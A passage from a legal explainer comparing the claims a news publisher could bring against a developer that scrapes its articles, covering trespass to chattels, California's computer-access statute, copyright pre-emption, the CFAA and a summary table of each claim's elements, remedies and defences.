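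Unlike the CFAA, trespass has no $5,000 minimum. It can also cover free pages, which is why Judge Berzon mentioned it in *hiQ*. Copyright law is less likely to displace it, since overloading a server is clearly different from copying an article. But most newspapers would probably see higher hosting bills before any server failure, and compensation for those bills would be modest.

### State computer laws

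California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) seems better suited to scraping than the CFAA. One of its offences covers anyone who "knowingly accesses" a computer and without permission takes, copies or uses data from it. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that only the taking, not the access, must be unauthorised. Unlike the CFAA, the CDAFA has no $5,000 loss threshold. It allows three years to sue and lets a court award legal fees and, in bad cases, punitive damages. It can also apply when someone in one state accesses a computer in another, so a newspaper outside California could argue that it covers a developer based in San Francisco.

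Courts have removed much of the advantage of that wording in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, Amazon's suit against Perplexity and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In *Kadrey*, copyright law displaced the claim because the authors who sued alleged no intrusion into their own computers. A publisher can avoid that result by proving an intrusion, but it then needs nearly the same facts as for a CFAA claim.

Section 301 does not pre-empt the CFAA because it expressly leaves rights and remedies under other federal statutes intact. A publisher with a valid CFAA claim can therefore plead it alongside its copyright claim without showing an extra element. Judges can still read the CFAA narrowly to keep it from becoming a substitute for copyright law. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to let federal trademark law become a "species of mutant copyright law". The Ninth Circuit showed much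 the same concern when it refused to treat the CFAA as a misappropriation statute.

### The claims side by side

The table assumes a publisher that owns its articles and a developer that copied them directly from its website.

| Claim | What the publisher must prove | What it pays | What usually defeats it | Does it cover a free article? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Intentional access without authorisation, and a $5,000 loss in a year | Economic damages and an injunction | An open page, or too little technological loss | Probably not |
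| Anti-circumvention | The developer bypassed a measure that controlled access to a copyrighted work | Actual losses, or $200 to $2,500 per act, and an injunction | A measure that only asks, such as robots.txt; a valid password, in some courts | Yes, if a bot test stood in front of it |
| Breach of contract | The developer accepted the terms, broke them and caused harm | Proven losses, or a sum fixed in the terms | No agreement, or pre-emption | Yes, if the developer accepted the terms |
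| Trespass to chattels | The crawler damaged the server or impaired its working | Cost of the harm, and an injunction | A server that kept working normally | Yes, if the server suffered |
| Copyright infringement | Ownership and copying | Actual losses and the infringer's profits, or $750 to $150,000 per work registered in time | Fair use | Yes |
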